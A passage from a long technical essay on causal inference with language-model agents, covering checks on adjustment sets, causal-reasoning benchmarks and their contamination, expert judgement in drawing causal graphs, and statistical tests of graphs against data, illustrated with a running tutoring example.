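The gain persists although two thirds of the graphs contain errors, which fits the theorem that only the part of the graph near the question matters. But these texts are easier than real ones. A language model wrote the two harder versions, and Vaidya and colleagues kept only texts from which an automatic extractor could recover the graph exactly. Admitting less faithful texts lowered the gains by less than three points, though accuracy fell for every method. Even the narrative about PKC states outright that it "drives" both of the other proteins. A real report on tutoring would probably mention some arrows, leave others to the reader's common sense, and give almost no information about which arrows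 are absent.

It is simpler, and often better, to merge the graphs from several traces and have a program compute the adjustment set from the result than to score each trace. Vaidya and colleagues compared the two methods on a separate collection of 80 graphs, using only cases where at least one trace contained a readable graph. When the text stated each arrow, the merging method was correct in 92.8% of cases, compared with 83.7% for CALVER, which scores the traces. When the text described mechanisms, the figures were 96.7% and 82.4%. Merging can beat even a perfect choice among the traces, because it can produce a correct set when all the proposed ones are wrong.

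On narratives, CALVER scored 85.6% and direct solving scored 83.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Vaidya and colleagues recommend checking individual traces when readings of a text differ, but their narrative results show at most a tie between the two methods.

It is also hard to tell when a merged graph is reliable, even if the traces agree. On narratives, the typical agreement between two traces' graphs was 0.92 out of 1, but the merged graph was exactly right in only 17% of cases. Traces that misread a text tend to misread it in the same way, so an agent can read a document five times and draw the same wrong graph each time.

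A restatement can also be in the correct format and still be wrong. In a test with logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, the model restated the clues in a readable format more than 92% of the time, but in puzzles with five people, only 45% of the restatements matched the clues. CALVER's gain over voting was 16 points on the five-person puzzles, compared with 37 points on the four-person ones.

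### How well current models do on their own

All of these traces came from open models released in 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters. Current frontier models are far stronger, and older models' scores on benchmarks such as CLEAR and CLadder are mainly of historical interest. Newer evidence is mixed, partly because the benchmarks have problems.

Numan (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification via Multi-Step Prompting*, gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Reasoner graphs and asked for adjustment sets. Answers were compared with the canonical set, which contains every permitted ancestor of the treatment or the outcome. On graphs with eight variables, the best single prompt produced this set 53% of the time, and a sequence of three prompts raised this to 83%. If parental anxiety (U1) and the pupil's curiosity (U2) were measured, the canonical set for the tutoring graph would be {A, U1, U2}, and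 {A} would count as wrong although it is valid. The percentages therefore understate how often the models would have named a valid set.

For the arithmetic of adjustment, current models seem to need little help. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared the direct answers of seven models with the answers that follow when the backdoor formula combines each model's own probabilities. On ten backdoor items the two nearly always matched. The exceptions were a DeepSeek and a GLM model, both on a question about 300 batteries from two production lines, used under a slow or a fast regime:

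| Line | Share of all batteries | Kept capacity, slow | Kept capacity, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 54% | 79% | 13% |
| Newer | 46% | 39% | 44% |

If every battery were used fast, 0.54 × 13% + 0.46 × 44%, or about 27.5%, would keep their capacity. The size of the GLM model's error suggests it answered 37.5%, the share among the batteries that actually were used fast. The model left out the production line, although it gave every number in the formula correctly when asked for each separately. Recomputing the result from the model's own numbers, as CALVER's fifth check does, would have caught this error. But there were only ten items, and they test the formula more than the choice of variables.

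Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, the 2023 benchmark also used to test DoVerifier. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust such scores in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They generated 9,866 new questions with the benchmark's own software. Accuracy rose steadily with a model's release date, but developers trained many of the newer models after CLadder became public.

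They then removed the description of the graph and the background conditions, without which the questions have no unique answer. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities, the models stayed well above chance. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, was given only superficial features of the wording and the numbers. It averaged 87% accuracy and got every collider question right. Many of the questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease.

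Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data, but they can't confirm this because the developers don't publish that data. Their experiment shows that one can answer CLadder's questions without using the graph, so a high score is poor evidence that a model checks paths correctly. It doesn't show how the same models would perform on questions that require the graph.

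A newer benchmark, *CausalDS*, comes closer to that. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated random causal models, had a language model write a story around each graph, and produced matching data. Twelve agents that could run their own code then answered questions about the stories and data. Every agent reconstructed the graphs from the stories almost perfectly. They did much better than the small models that Vaidya and colleagues tested, although here too an audit had made sure that the stories matched the graphs.

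The agents differed much more in deciding what the graph allows. Leban and colleagues gave them two exams, one modelled on published studies and one deliberately hard. These are the shares of correct answers on questions with a right-or-wrong answer, many of which test whether the agent declines to estimate an effect that the graph does not identify:

| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
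| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect is identifiable when the graph does not support this, usually because the story contained an instrument. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and soil permeability, which nobody has measured, influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but as with parental anxiety in the tutoring example, the graph alone is not enough to identify the effect. The benchmark makes no extra assumption, such as an equal effect on every field, so the correct answer is that the effect is not identifiable. An agent that openly stated such an assumption and called the effect identifiable would be marked wrong, even though its answer would be defensible.

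Leban and colleagues also found that some agents get nearly all identifiable effects right but decline to answer on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. Many verdicts changed between runs. On the hard exam, GLM 5.3 answered 89.7% of the right-or-wrong questions correctly in at least one of three runs, but only 68.0% in all three. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.8% correctly in at least one run and 86.6% in all three.

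### What an external check still adds

A deterministic check is best suited to an agent that draws the right graph but misjudges what follows from it. The agent can give its graph to a program, which can determine whether the effect is identifiable and which adjustment sets are valid. Leban and colleagues used one such program, DoWhy, to decide which average effects their agents should have declined to estimate. The agents read the stories accurately enough that running such a program on their own graphs would have avoided most of their false claims of identification.

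With a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, the check will usually agree with the agent's answer. It is still worth running, because CALVER scores a trace in at most 8 milliseconds and a supervisor can't spot the occasional wrong answer from the prose. The benefit is much larger for weaker models, but a program that solves the problem from the extracted graph will usually do better than one that chooses among the model's attempts.

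The check can't correct an agent's misreading of a text. If a report on tutoring never mentions that anxious parents ring the school more often, the agent may well leave that arrow out of its graph, and a program that checks the graph can't detect the omission.

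## Judging whether the graph is right

The learning difficulties (H) from the front-door example do the most damage when nobody has drawn them. We go back to the original tutoring equations, in which an extra hour raises scores both directly and through practice, and add H to two of them:

```
X = A + U1 + H + noise                   tutoring hours
Y = 0.5X + 0.5M + A + U2 - 3H + noise    exam score
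```

H has variance 1 and is independent of the other causes, and an extra hour of tutoring still adds one point. The agent uses the tutoring graph without H and adjusts for parental education (A). {A} passes the backdoor test on that graph, a second computation confirms the estimate, and the agent reports that tutoring has no effect.

The estimate is 0.00 for the same reason as in the front-door example. Among pupils whose parents have equal education, the variance of hours is 3, with one unit each from anxiety, learning difficulties and noise. An extra hour therefore predicts a third of a unit more H, which cancels the one point that the hour adds.

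If H raises hours by a and changes scores by b, the slope is 1 + ab/(2 + a²). With a = 1, the agent would report 0.67 for b = −1, zero for b = −3 and −1 for b = −6. The checker returns the same result each time because the agent's graph is the same. More records or independence tests don't reveal the mistake, as with the agent's earlier wrong graph. To find it, somebody has to know that some pupils have undiagnosed difficulties and that their parents respond by buying tutoring.

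### What an expert has to decide

Graph rules take at least nine kinds of judgement as given:

| Judgement | A question about tutoring | Can the graph hold the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of variables | Is an hour alone with a tutor the same as an hour in a group of ten? | Only if the analyst splits the variable |
| Missing arrows | Do high fees ever make a family cut its hours? | Yes, as an arrow |
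| Unmeasured common causes | Why else do families buy tutoring, and does that reason also affect scores? | Yes, as an unmeasured variable or a two-headed arrow |
| Time order | Did the school count contacts before tutoring began? | Yes, with a separate variable for each date |
| Entry into the data | Which pupils have no record? | Yes, as a variable for being in the file |
| Measurement error | Who reported the hours, and from memory? | Yes, as a variable for the recorded value, but without the size of the error |
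| Effects between pupils | Does one pupil's tutoring change another's score? | Not in a graph of a single pupil |
| Feedback | Do parents buy more hours after a bad mark? | Only spread over several dates, since the graph has no cycles |
| Effect wanted | Should the answer include gains through practice? | No, it belongs to the question |

The numbers for the remaining judgements come from the equations without H, so that each fault shows up separately.

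Broad labels can hide a problem that a finer graph would show. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health studies that used causal graphs. Of the 144 that made a graph available, 17% had at least one node that stood for several variables. If an agent draws "family background" as one node, and the label covers both parental education and family-teacher contacts (C), adjusting for it means adjusting for {A, C}, and the estimate is 0.80.

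Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is theory or evidence against it. This is a good habit, but it can't replace judgement. If every pair of measured variables gets an arrow, contacts become a common cause of hours and scores, {A, C} passes the test, and the estimate is again 0.80. If the unmeasured variables get all their arrows too, anxiety affects scores directly and no adjustment set exists, so an expert who wants an answer has to justify leaving some arrows out.

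A program can work out which ones. We added each of the 18 missing arrows to the tutoring graph, in every direction that creates no cycle, and repeated the backdoor test on {A}. Ten of the gaps make no difference to the verdict. The set fails if any of these arrows exists:

- anxiety to curiosity, or curiosity to anxiety;
- anxiety to practice;
- anxiety to scores;
- curiosity to hours;
- contacts to hours;
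- contacts to practice;
- contacts to scores;
- contacts to parental education.

Nobody would worry about the last of these, but a teacher who hears from a family might well recommend a tutor, so the expert's time is better spent on that arrow than on the effect of fees. The same program would find the danger of H only if it also tried a two-headed arrow between each pair of variables, including pairs already joined by an ordinary arrow.

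Time order often decides which way an arrow points, and data collected all at once may not reveal that order. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) gives the example of exercise and heart disease. Body mass index may be a confounder, because heavy people find exercise harder, or a mediator, because exercise reduces weight. If a study measures body mass index every year, the analyst can adjust for the value from the year before the exercise. The contacts in the tutoring example need dates for the same reason.

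Feedback also calls for splitting variables, in this case by term. If parents buy more tutoring hours after a bad mark, an agent may draw arrows both ways between hours and scores, and graph software will reject the cycle. Using separate variables for each term removes the cycle, but the first term's score then depends on earlier tutoring and affects later tutoring. An analyst who wants the effect of the whole sequence of hours can't simply hold that score fixed or leave it out.

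How cases are selected can bias an estimate even when the rest of the graph is right. Suppose the authority's file contains only pupils with above-average scores. The regression on hours and education then gives about 0.68 instead of 1. The analyst can represent this selection by adding a variable for being in the file, with an arrow into it from scores. Every adjustment set includes that variable, because the analyst sees only pupils who are in the file. {A} plus the file variable then fails the backdoor test. The test can detect this problem only if someone specifies how pupils came to be in the file.

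Measurement error in either the treatment or a confounder can bias the estimate. If the records contain hours plus an error of variance 1, adjusting for A gives an estimate of 0.67. If the error is in parental education instead, the estimate is 1.20, because adjusting for the recorded value removes only part of the confounding.

When pupils affect each other, an estimate that is right for one pupil may be wrong for a policy that covers all of them. Suppose an exam board fixes in advance how many pupils get each grade. A pupil who has more tutoring than others moves up the ranking, but an extra hour for everybody would not change the average grade. A graph of a single pupil can't show this because it leaves out the other pupils' tutoring.

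The last judgement is which effect the analysis is meant to estimate. Only 21% of the articles that Tennant and colleagues reviewed named it. Adjusting for {A, M} gives 0.50, which is the correct value for the part of tutoring's effect that doesn't run through practice (M), but not for the total effect. A checker that assumes the analysis is estimating a total effect would therefore reject a correct analysis of the direct effect.

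### Drawing the whole graph or asking for less

*Confounder selection via iterative graph expansion* (Guo and Zhao, 2023) lists four steps required before anyone can apply the backdoor criterion: thinking of all relevant variables, measured or not; deciding on all causal relations among them; understanding how a graph encodes assumptions; and drawing the graph. The finished graph can also be used to answer questions about independence, instruments and front-door sets, but it may be more than anyone needs to find a single adjustment set.

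VanderWeele proposes adjusting for every measured pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. The rule is called the disjunctive cause criterion because causing either one is enough for inclusion. To apply it, the analyst needs to know only whether each variable causes the treatment and whether it causes the outcome. In the tutoring example, the rule includes parental education and excludes contacts, so it selects {A}.

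The disjunctive rule also improves on the common advice to adjust only for shared causes of treatment and outcome. Suppose unmeasured neighbourhood wealth affects both how many hours of tutoring families buy and how good the local school is. School quality affects scores but not hours, so it isn't a shared cause and the common advice leaves it out. The disjunctive rule includes it because it affects scores, and adjusting for it closes the path from hours through wealth and school quality to scores.

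The rule is guaranteed to select a valid adjustment set if at least one subset of the measured variables is valid. When H is present, no subset is valid, but the rule still selects {A}, and the estimate is 0.00. Guo and Zhao object that checking whether a valid subset exists can be as hard as choosing the confounders.

VanderWeele adds two qualifications for cases where some confounding remains. One is to leave out known instruments. In the world with H, if somebody had measured parental anxiety, the rule would include it as a cause of tutoring, and the estimate would fall from 0.00 to −0.50. Anxiety explains part of the harmless variation in hours, so among equally anxious parents a larger share of the remaining variation comes from H.

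The other qualification is to include stand-ins for an unmeasured common cause. If the school has a reading test that equals H plus noise of variance 1, adjusting for the test as well as A raises the estimate from 0.00 to 0.40. Stand-ins usually reduce bias, but VanderWeele warns against variables that reflect one cause of the treatment and a different cause of the outcome. Contacts are such a variable because they reflect both anxiety and curiosity.

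Guo and Zhao let a program ask the questions, and the expert never draws a graph. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with the treatment and the outcome, joined by a dashed line that means "possibly confounded".
2. Pick a dashed line and ask whether its two ends have a common cause whose influence the variables chosen so far don't already block. If not, delete the line.
3. If they do, ask for measured variables that block it. This may be the common cause itself or variables that carry all of its influence to one of the two ends. Repeat until no common cause is left, then delete the line, add the variables, and join each of them to every other variable with a dashed line.
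4. If nothing measured can block the common cause, make the line solid.
5. Stop when no chain of lines connects the treatment to the outcome. The added variables are then a valid adjustment set. If solid lines alone connect them, this attempt has failed.

In the tutoring example without H, the program prompts the expert for a common cause of hours and scores. The expert names parental education and, when prompted again, says there are no others. The program then prompts for a common cause of parental education and scores. There is none, so the program removes the line between them, which breaks the chain and makes {A} the answer. The program reaches this answer without the expert saying anything about contacts, practice or fees.

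An expert who knows about learning difficulties (H) would name them when asked for another common cause. Nobody has measured H or anything between H and either end, so the line becomes solid and the program reports that no adjustment set exists. An expert who has never thought of H will say "no", and the result is {A} again. The procedure can't supply knowledge the expert lacks, but the expert does have to answer a direct question about other common causes, whereas someone drawing a graph can stop without considering them.

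The follow-up questions guard against bias from adjusting for a collider. Suppose contacts did affect both hours and scores, while anxiety and curiosity still affected contacts. Contacts would then be both a common cause and a collider, so adjusting for them would block one path and open another. After adding contacts, the program prompts the expert for common causes of contacts and hours, and of contacts and scores. The expert names anxiety for the first pair and curiosity for the second, and the adjustment set must include at least one of them.

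Guo and Zhao prove that every set the program returns is valid if the expert's answers are correct. To find all the smallest valid sets, the expert also has to list every smallest way of blocking the common causes at each step. This can be difficult, since the first question alone has seven correct answers in their worked example about warming up and sports injuries. They demonstrate the procedure on graphs that are already known, so it is still unclear whether experts answer such questions more reliably than they draw graphs.

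### Objections to causal graphs

Some critics doubt that graphs are the right place for these judgements. In a 2010 essay, *Beware of the DAG!*, the statistician Philip Dawid warned against treating a summary of independences as a statement about causes. If only hours and practice are measured, a graph with X → M fits any data as well as one with M → X, so the direction has to come from somewhere else. Dawid wanted such assumptions stated separately, for instance with an extra variable that records whether a value arose naturally or through an intervention. Pearl's definition of an intervention partly answers this, because it gives every arrow a meaning when somebody changes the system without side effects.

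In *The tale wagged by the DAG* (2016), the epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith objected that graphs and counterfactual reasoning had begun to determine which questions epidemiologists ask and what they accept as a cause. They would rather weigh rival explanations against many kinds of evidence. The H example supports them on this point. A trial that assigned tutoring hours at random and found an effect near 1 would immediately cast doubt on the 0.00, while somebody could study the agent's graph for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Tony Blakely and colleagues replied that graphs are tools, not a theory of causation, so using them doesn't exclude other evidence.

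The economist Guido Imbens wrote in 2020 that graphs had few convincing applications in economics and that they don't easily express assumptions such as monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an instrument moves treatment in the same direction for everyone it affects. This assumption would rule out the families who cut their hours when anxious, and therefore the instrument ratio of −2 in a world where every pupil benefits. Imbens prefers potential outcomes, which here are the scores a pupil would get at each number of hours. Pearl replied that people can hardly judge whether hours are independent of hypothetical scores unless they picture the mechanisms that produce both.

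Changing the notation doesn't fix the omission of H. An economist who says that hours are as good as random among pupils with equally educated parents makes the same mistake as the agent that left H out of its graph. Tennant and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether graphs lead to more accurate estimates, but consider the gain in transparency harder to deny. Transparency matters most to a checker, because a person who knows about H can point to where it is missing from the graph.

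### How researchers justify their graphs

This transparency is often missing in practice. Tennant and colleagues reviewed articles from 1999 to 2017 and found that 38% made no graph available. The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and half of the graphs had fewer than 46% of the possible arrows. Only 37% of the graphs included any unmeasured variable. Eight of the 144 graphs came with a citation for at least one arrow, and no article reported checking its graph against its data.

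A more recent review suggests that even the most selective journals do little better. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Of these, 15% had published evidence for their arrows, another 15% had only a claim that such evidence existed, and 70% had neither. Authors reported consulting experts for 15% of the graphs, and only three graphs showed a collider.

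These figures probably understate the problem. Both reviews counted evidence for the arrows researchers drew, but as Tennant and colleagues argue, omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. A study could cite a paper for every arrow in the tutoring graph and still give no reason for leaving out H.

Researchers also depart from their own graphs. Deng and Du found that in 54% of cases the adjustment differed from what the graph implied. Some studies left out confounders shown in their graphs, mostly because the data were missing, and 32% adjusted for extra variables. Deng and Du did not examine how much this changed the results. A program can easily catch such mismatches if the graph is in a format it can read. The program should read the graph instead of a person, because Tennant and colleagues miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the graphs on first reading.

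There is little advice on how to build a graph. The scoping review *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* included only eleven papers and resources, six of which discuss using graphs to guide data analysis.

### Language models as a source of knowledge

An agent that builds its own graph depends on what its language model has learned about the subject. The agents that Leban and colleagues tested read a graph from a story. It is harder than that to supply an arrow, or a cause like H, that no available document mentions.

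In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 picked the cause correctly in 97% of the pairs in a standard benchmark. In each pair, such as altitude and temperature, one variable was known to affect the other, and the model only had to choose the direction. The test therefore didn't cover missing arrows or unmeasured causes.

In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that language models might be "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text. According to Huntington-Klein and Murray's *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024), they found that models of the GPT-3 generation did fairly poorly even on basic causal links, and somewhat better once given the correct facts. Huntington-Klein and Murray then asked whether repetition might be enough, since a model trained on text where experts list the confounders for a problem could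 repeat them without any causal reasoning.

The Coronary Drug Project was a trial of heart drugs in men who had already had a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as instructed and men who didn't. A placebo can hardly explain that, so the men must have differed in other ways. In 1980, analysts adjusted for what they had measured and reduced the difference to 9.4 points. Later analysts chose confounders more carefully, used better methods and reduced it to 2.5 points. Expert judgement about the graph had improved a great deal between the published analyses.

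GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 172 candidate variables from this trial, including 60 that no expert study had selected. In one of the better set-ups, Claude classed 80–86% of the experts' confounders as confounders, but also 65–74% of the variables that experts had rejected. A "yes" from Claude was therefore weak evidence. If half of all candidates are real confounders, a "yes" raises the probability that a given candidate is one from 50% to 52–57%.

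Part of this comes from how Huntington-Klein and Murray scored that set-up. They asked the model separately about the variable's link with pill-taking and with death. A variable counted as a confounder if the model's answers linked it statistically to both, even if they ruled out any causal link. Family-teacher contacts would count as a confounder under this rule. But the models also did not separate the groups well when asked directly whether a variable was a confounder.

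The models' answers were also unstable. Over ten repetitions of the same question, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for between 40% and 63% of the variables, depending on the type of question, and Claude for between 65% and 76%. Changing the order of the answer options switched GPT-4o from "never a confounder" to "always a confounder", or the reverse, for 16% of the variables. Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that the experts may sometimes be wrong where a model disagrees with them, but answers that change with the order of the options aren't convincing evidence against the experts.

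All three models date from 2024, and current ones might do much better. Huntington-Klein and Murray offer their code so that others can repeat the test. But their paper includes the experts' lists, which may be in a newer model's training data, so a fair repetition would need a problem for which experts have not yet published a list of confounders.

*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. It uses several statistical algorithms to propose arrows from data and asks the model only about pairs on which they disagree. It first tests the model on 30 pairs on which the algorithms agree, then weights the model's answers by how far its accuracy exceeds chance. If the model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms 70%, the model gets 77% of the weight. On a benchmark with 76 variables, the resulting graph needed 28 corrections to match the true one, compared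 with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model. The weighting assumes that the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, but disputed pairs may well be harder for the model too.

In *Causal Ensemble Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) never ask the language model about a causal relation directly, because vague or misleading variable names can produce false answers. The model only rates how credible each algorithm is on a borderline case, and it can't add a link between two variables that no algorithm has found.

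Both methods did well on benchmark graphs, but that doesn't test whether they agree with people who work in a field. Neither can find H, the variable whose omission ruins the tutoring estimate, because they only connect variables already in the data and nobody recorded H.

Models also judge the strength of effects unreliably, and whether leaving out H matters depends on how strong its effects are. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave four models correct graphs from seven real applications and asked for the coefficients. The three larger models, including GPT-5.4, answered identical prompts differently, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. On one graph, GPT-5.4's error fell from 1.96 to 0.90 after the researchers added a false arrow, which suggests that its numbers had little to do with the graph.

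For now, a language model is probably more useful for suggesting common causes than for judging them. A current model would very likely mention that some children are struggling if asked why parents buy tutoring. Its tendency to say "yes" too often does less harm in this role, since an expert can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute, while overlooking H makes an effect of 1 look like 0. In Guo and Zhao's procedure, the model could suggest candidates each time the program prompts for another common cause, and somebody who knows the schools could decide which to accept. If the agent added every suggestion to its adjustment set without this review, it would soon be adjusting for contacts and practice.

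## Testing the graph against data

Some of a graph's missing arrows imply that two variables are independent, possibly given others. D-separation identifies these predictions, which are called the graph's testable implications. An analyst can check one when the data include every variable in it.

The pupils' records contain parental education (A), contacts (C), hours (X), practice (M), fees (D) and scores (Y), which make 15 pairs. The tutoring graph predicts an independence for seven of them:

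- education and contacts are independent;
- practice is independent of education and of contacts, given hours;
- fees are independent of education, contacts, practice and scores, given hours.

Textor, van der Zander and colleagues (2017), in *Robust causal inference using directed acyclic graphs*, describe a simple way to test such a claim with DAGitty's R package. To test whether practice and education are independent given hours, the program regresses each on hours and correlates the residuals, the parts that hours doesn't explain. In the tutoring data the residuals are uncorrelated, as the graph predicts.

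Now suppose that the agent's tutoring graph is wrong in one of two ways. Educated parents may also make their children practise, so that each unit of education adds 0.2 units of practice at equal hours. Or the unrecorded learning difficulties (H) may raise hours and lower scores, as in the previous section. With unlimited data, the seven tests and the estimate come out as follows:

| Pair | Held fixed | Graph is right | Arrow A → M omitted | H omitted |
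|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M and A | X | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| M and C | X | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| D and A | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and C | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and M | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and Y | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Estimated effect, adjusting for A* | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The omitted arrow breaks two predictions, so data can expose it. Yet {A} stays valid, because adjusting for A blocks the extra backdoor path X ← A → M → Y. Omitting learning difficulties breaks no prediction, because they influence only hours and scores. An arrow already joins those two, so the graph doesn't predict that they are independent. The tests would reject the graph that gives the right answer and pass the one that gives zero, so their results don't show whether an adjustment set is valid.

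A failed test can reveal an error that affects which variables to adjust for. Textor and colleagues use a graph of warm-up exercises and sports injuries that lacks an arrow from team motivation to warming up. Three of its 64 testable implications fail, and all three concern those two variables. Adding the arrow reduces the number of minimal adjustment sets from four to three, so one of the original four was wrong. But the failures alone don't show that a missing arrow is the cause, because an unmeasured common cause or measurement error could also produce them.

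### Sample size, multiple tests and the choice of test

With 50 pupils, a test at the 5% level would detect the correlation of 0.16 only about 20% of the time. With 200 pupils it would do so 62% of the time, and with 1,000 almost always. A small study can therefore pass all seven tests because it has too few pupils to detect the correlation.

Algorithms that build graphs from data usually delete an arrow whenever a test fails to find dependence. In *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, Malinsky (2024) proposes deleting it only if the data rule out any association above a chosen threshold, because a missing arrow is more likely to bias an estimate than a superfluous one. With a threshold of 0.1, 200 pupils are too few to justify deleting an arrow, since even a measured correlation of exactly zero would not rule out a true correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 pupils, if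 the true correlation were zero, the test would delete the arrow nearly nine times in ten.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 50,000 pupils, a correlation of 0.02 is highly significant, but it may reflect only a minor flaw in the questionnaire. R Documentation's *Test Graph against Data* describes an option that makes DAGitty ignore deviations below a chosen size.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would fail about 30% of the time even if the graph were right. Textor and colleagues recommend the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, the next by six, and so on. The correction makes the tests less sensitive, so with 200 pupils the chance of detecting the omitted arrow falls from 62% to about 34%.

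In an applied example, *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children in a Cohort* tested 165 implications of two related graphs and found four p-values below 0.05, all above 0.04. Chance alone would produce about eight. The researchers added no arrows, which seems right, though a common cause like H could still be missing from both graphs.

The test also has to suit the shape of the relationships. Suppose practice and fees each gain an extra 0.2 times the square of hours. The two are still independent given hours, but a straight-line regression leaves the curve in both sets of residuals. The residuals then have a correlation of 0.42, and the program would reject a correct graph. DAGitty can fit curves instead, and has other tests for categorical and mixed data. According to the course notes *Testing causal graphs*, the linear test still works acceptably when some variables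 are binary.

More flexible tests help, but every useful test relies on some assumption about the data. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test stays within its stated false-alarm rate for every continuous distribution, it can't detect any dependence better than chance. Tests that condition on many variables are especially unreliable, so an analyst may want to run only those that condition on a few.

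### Graphs that fit the same data

Even perfect tests leave some arrows open. The chain A → X → M and the fork A ← X → M both predict that education and practice are independent given hours, and neither predicts anything else. We can build a fork that reproduces the tutoring data for these three variables exactly:

```
Chain:  A = noise (variance 1)       Fork:  X = noise (variance 3)
        X = A + noise (variance 2)          A = X/3 + noise (variance 2/3)
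        M = X + noise (variance 1)          M = X + noise (variance 1)
```

Raising parental education by one unit adds an hour of tutoring in the chain and nothing in the fork, but no amount of data on these three variables can decide between the two graphs. They are Markov equivalent, meaning that they have the same testable implications. If no common cause has been left out, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. The collider A → X ← M is therefore not equivalent to the chain. It implies that education and practice are independent until hours are held fixed.

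Additional variables can settle the direction of some arrows. Education and contacts are independent overall but correlated among pupils with equal hours, so hours must be a collider between them (assuming faithfulness). If practice influenced hours, hours would also be a collider between education and practice, and those two would be uncorrelated. Their correlation is 0.5, so the arrow must run from hours to practice.

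Equivalence also explains why the agent's first mistake could not be detected from data. The graph with contacts as a common cause of hours and scores implies the same seven independences as the true graph, but the two call for different adjustment sets.

DAGitty can list the graphs equivalent to a given one and check whether an adjustment set is valid in all of them. Textor and colleagues tried this on a published graph about bilirubin and hypertension with 41 arrows. It is one of 40 equivalent graphs, and 11 of its arrows are reversed in at least one of the others. The recommended adjustment set is valid in all 40, so its validity doesn't depend on which way those 11 arrows point. The same holds for only 51 of the 136 effects one could study with the graph. The list covers only graphs with the same variables, so it can't include one that adds H.

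### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Real graphs nearly always fail some tests, and an analyst needs to know how many failures are too many. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, answer this by comparing the graph with shuffled copies of itself:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences fail in the data.
2. Shuffle the variable names on the graph at random, keeping the arrows in place, and count again. Repeat this many times.
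3. Find the share of shuffled graphs that have exactly the same implications as the original. If it is large, testing independences can't say much about this graph.
4. If that share is small, find the share of shuffled graphs that fail as few tests as the original or fewer. If this exceeds a threshold such as 5%, the graph counts as falsified, because it is no better than a random arrangement of the same arrows.

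The method tolerates many failed tests. In a dataset on cars, the accepted graph failed half of its tests but did far better than its shuffled copies. A graph of protein signals failed 8% of its tests, and about 3% of its shuffled copies performed equally well. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with partial knowledge. On three real datasets, the method falsified the graphs of those who knew the arrows among at most 80% of the variables. It also falsified the graphs that two of three discovery algorithms built from the protein data.

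Eulig and colleagues concede that "better than random" may sound like a weak requirement, though many of their graphs did not meet it. The more serious limit is equivalence. The agent's graph with contacts as a common cause has six variables, whose names can be arranged in 720 ways. With unlimited data from the tutoring equations, the agent's arrangement fails no test, and only one other arrangement, which swaps education and contacts, does equally well. The graph that led to the wrong answer of 0.80 therefore gets the best result the method can give.

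### Counting the effects that a wrong graph spoils

When the true graph is known, as in a benchmark, a developer can measure directly how much damage an error does. The usual measure, structural Hamming distance, counts the arrows that differ between the drawn graph and the true one. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes a measure that instead counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the drawn graph leads to a wrong conclusion about the first variable's effect on the second. For each pair, the test is whether adjusting for the first variable's parents in the drawn graph is valid in the true graph. If the drawn graph makes the second variable a parent of the first, it implies that the first has no effect on the second, and the test is whether that holds in the true graph.

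In one example with five variables, two graphs each differ from the true graph by one arrow. The one with an extra arrow gets all 20 effects right, while the one with a reversed arrow gets eight wrong. Extra arrows never make an effect wrong, provided the drawn graph contains all the true arrows and has no cycles. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by drawing every arrow that the true causal order allows. But a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable implications. As *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) notes, graphs with fewer arrows generally have more testable implications and are easier to falsify.

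We calculated the distance for this section's two errors on the graph with all nine variables, including H. Omitting the arrow from education to practice leads to wrong estimates of five of the 72 effects, all of them effects of practice. Omitting both of H's arrows gives the same distance, but the five wrong estimates include that of the effect of hours on scores, the only effect the education authority asked about.

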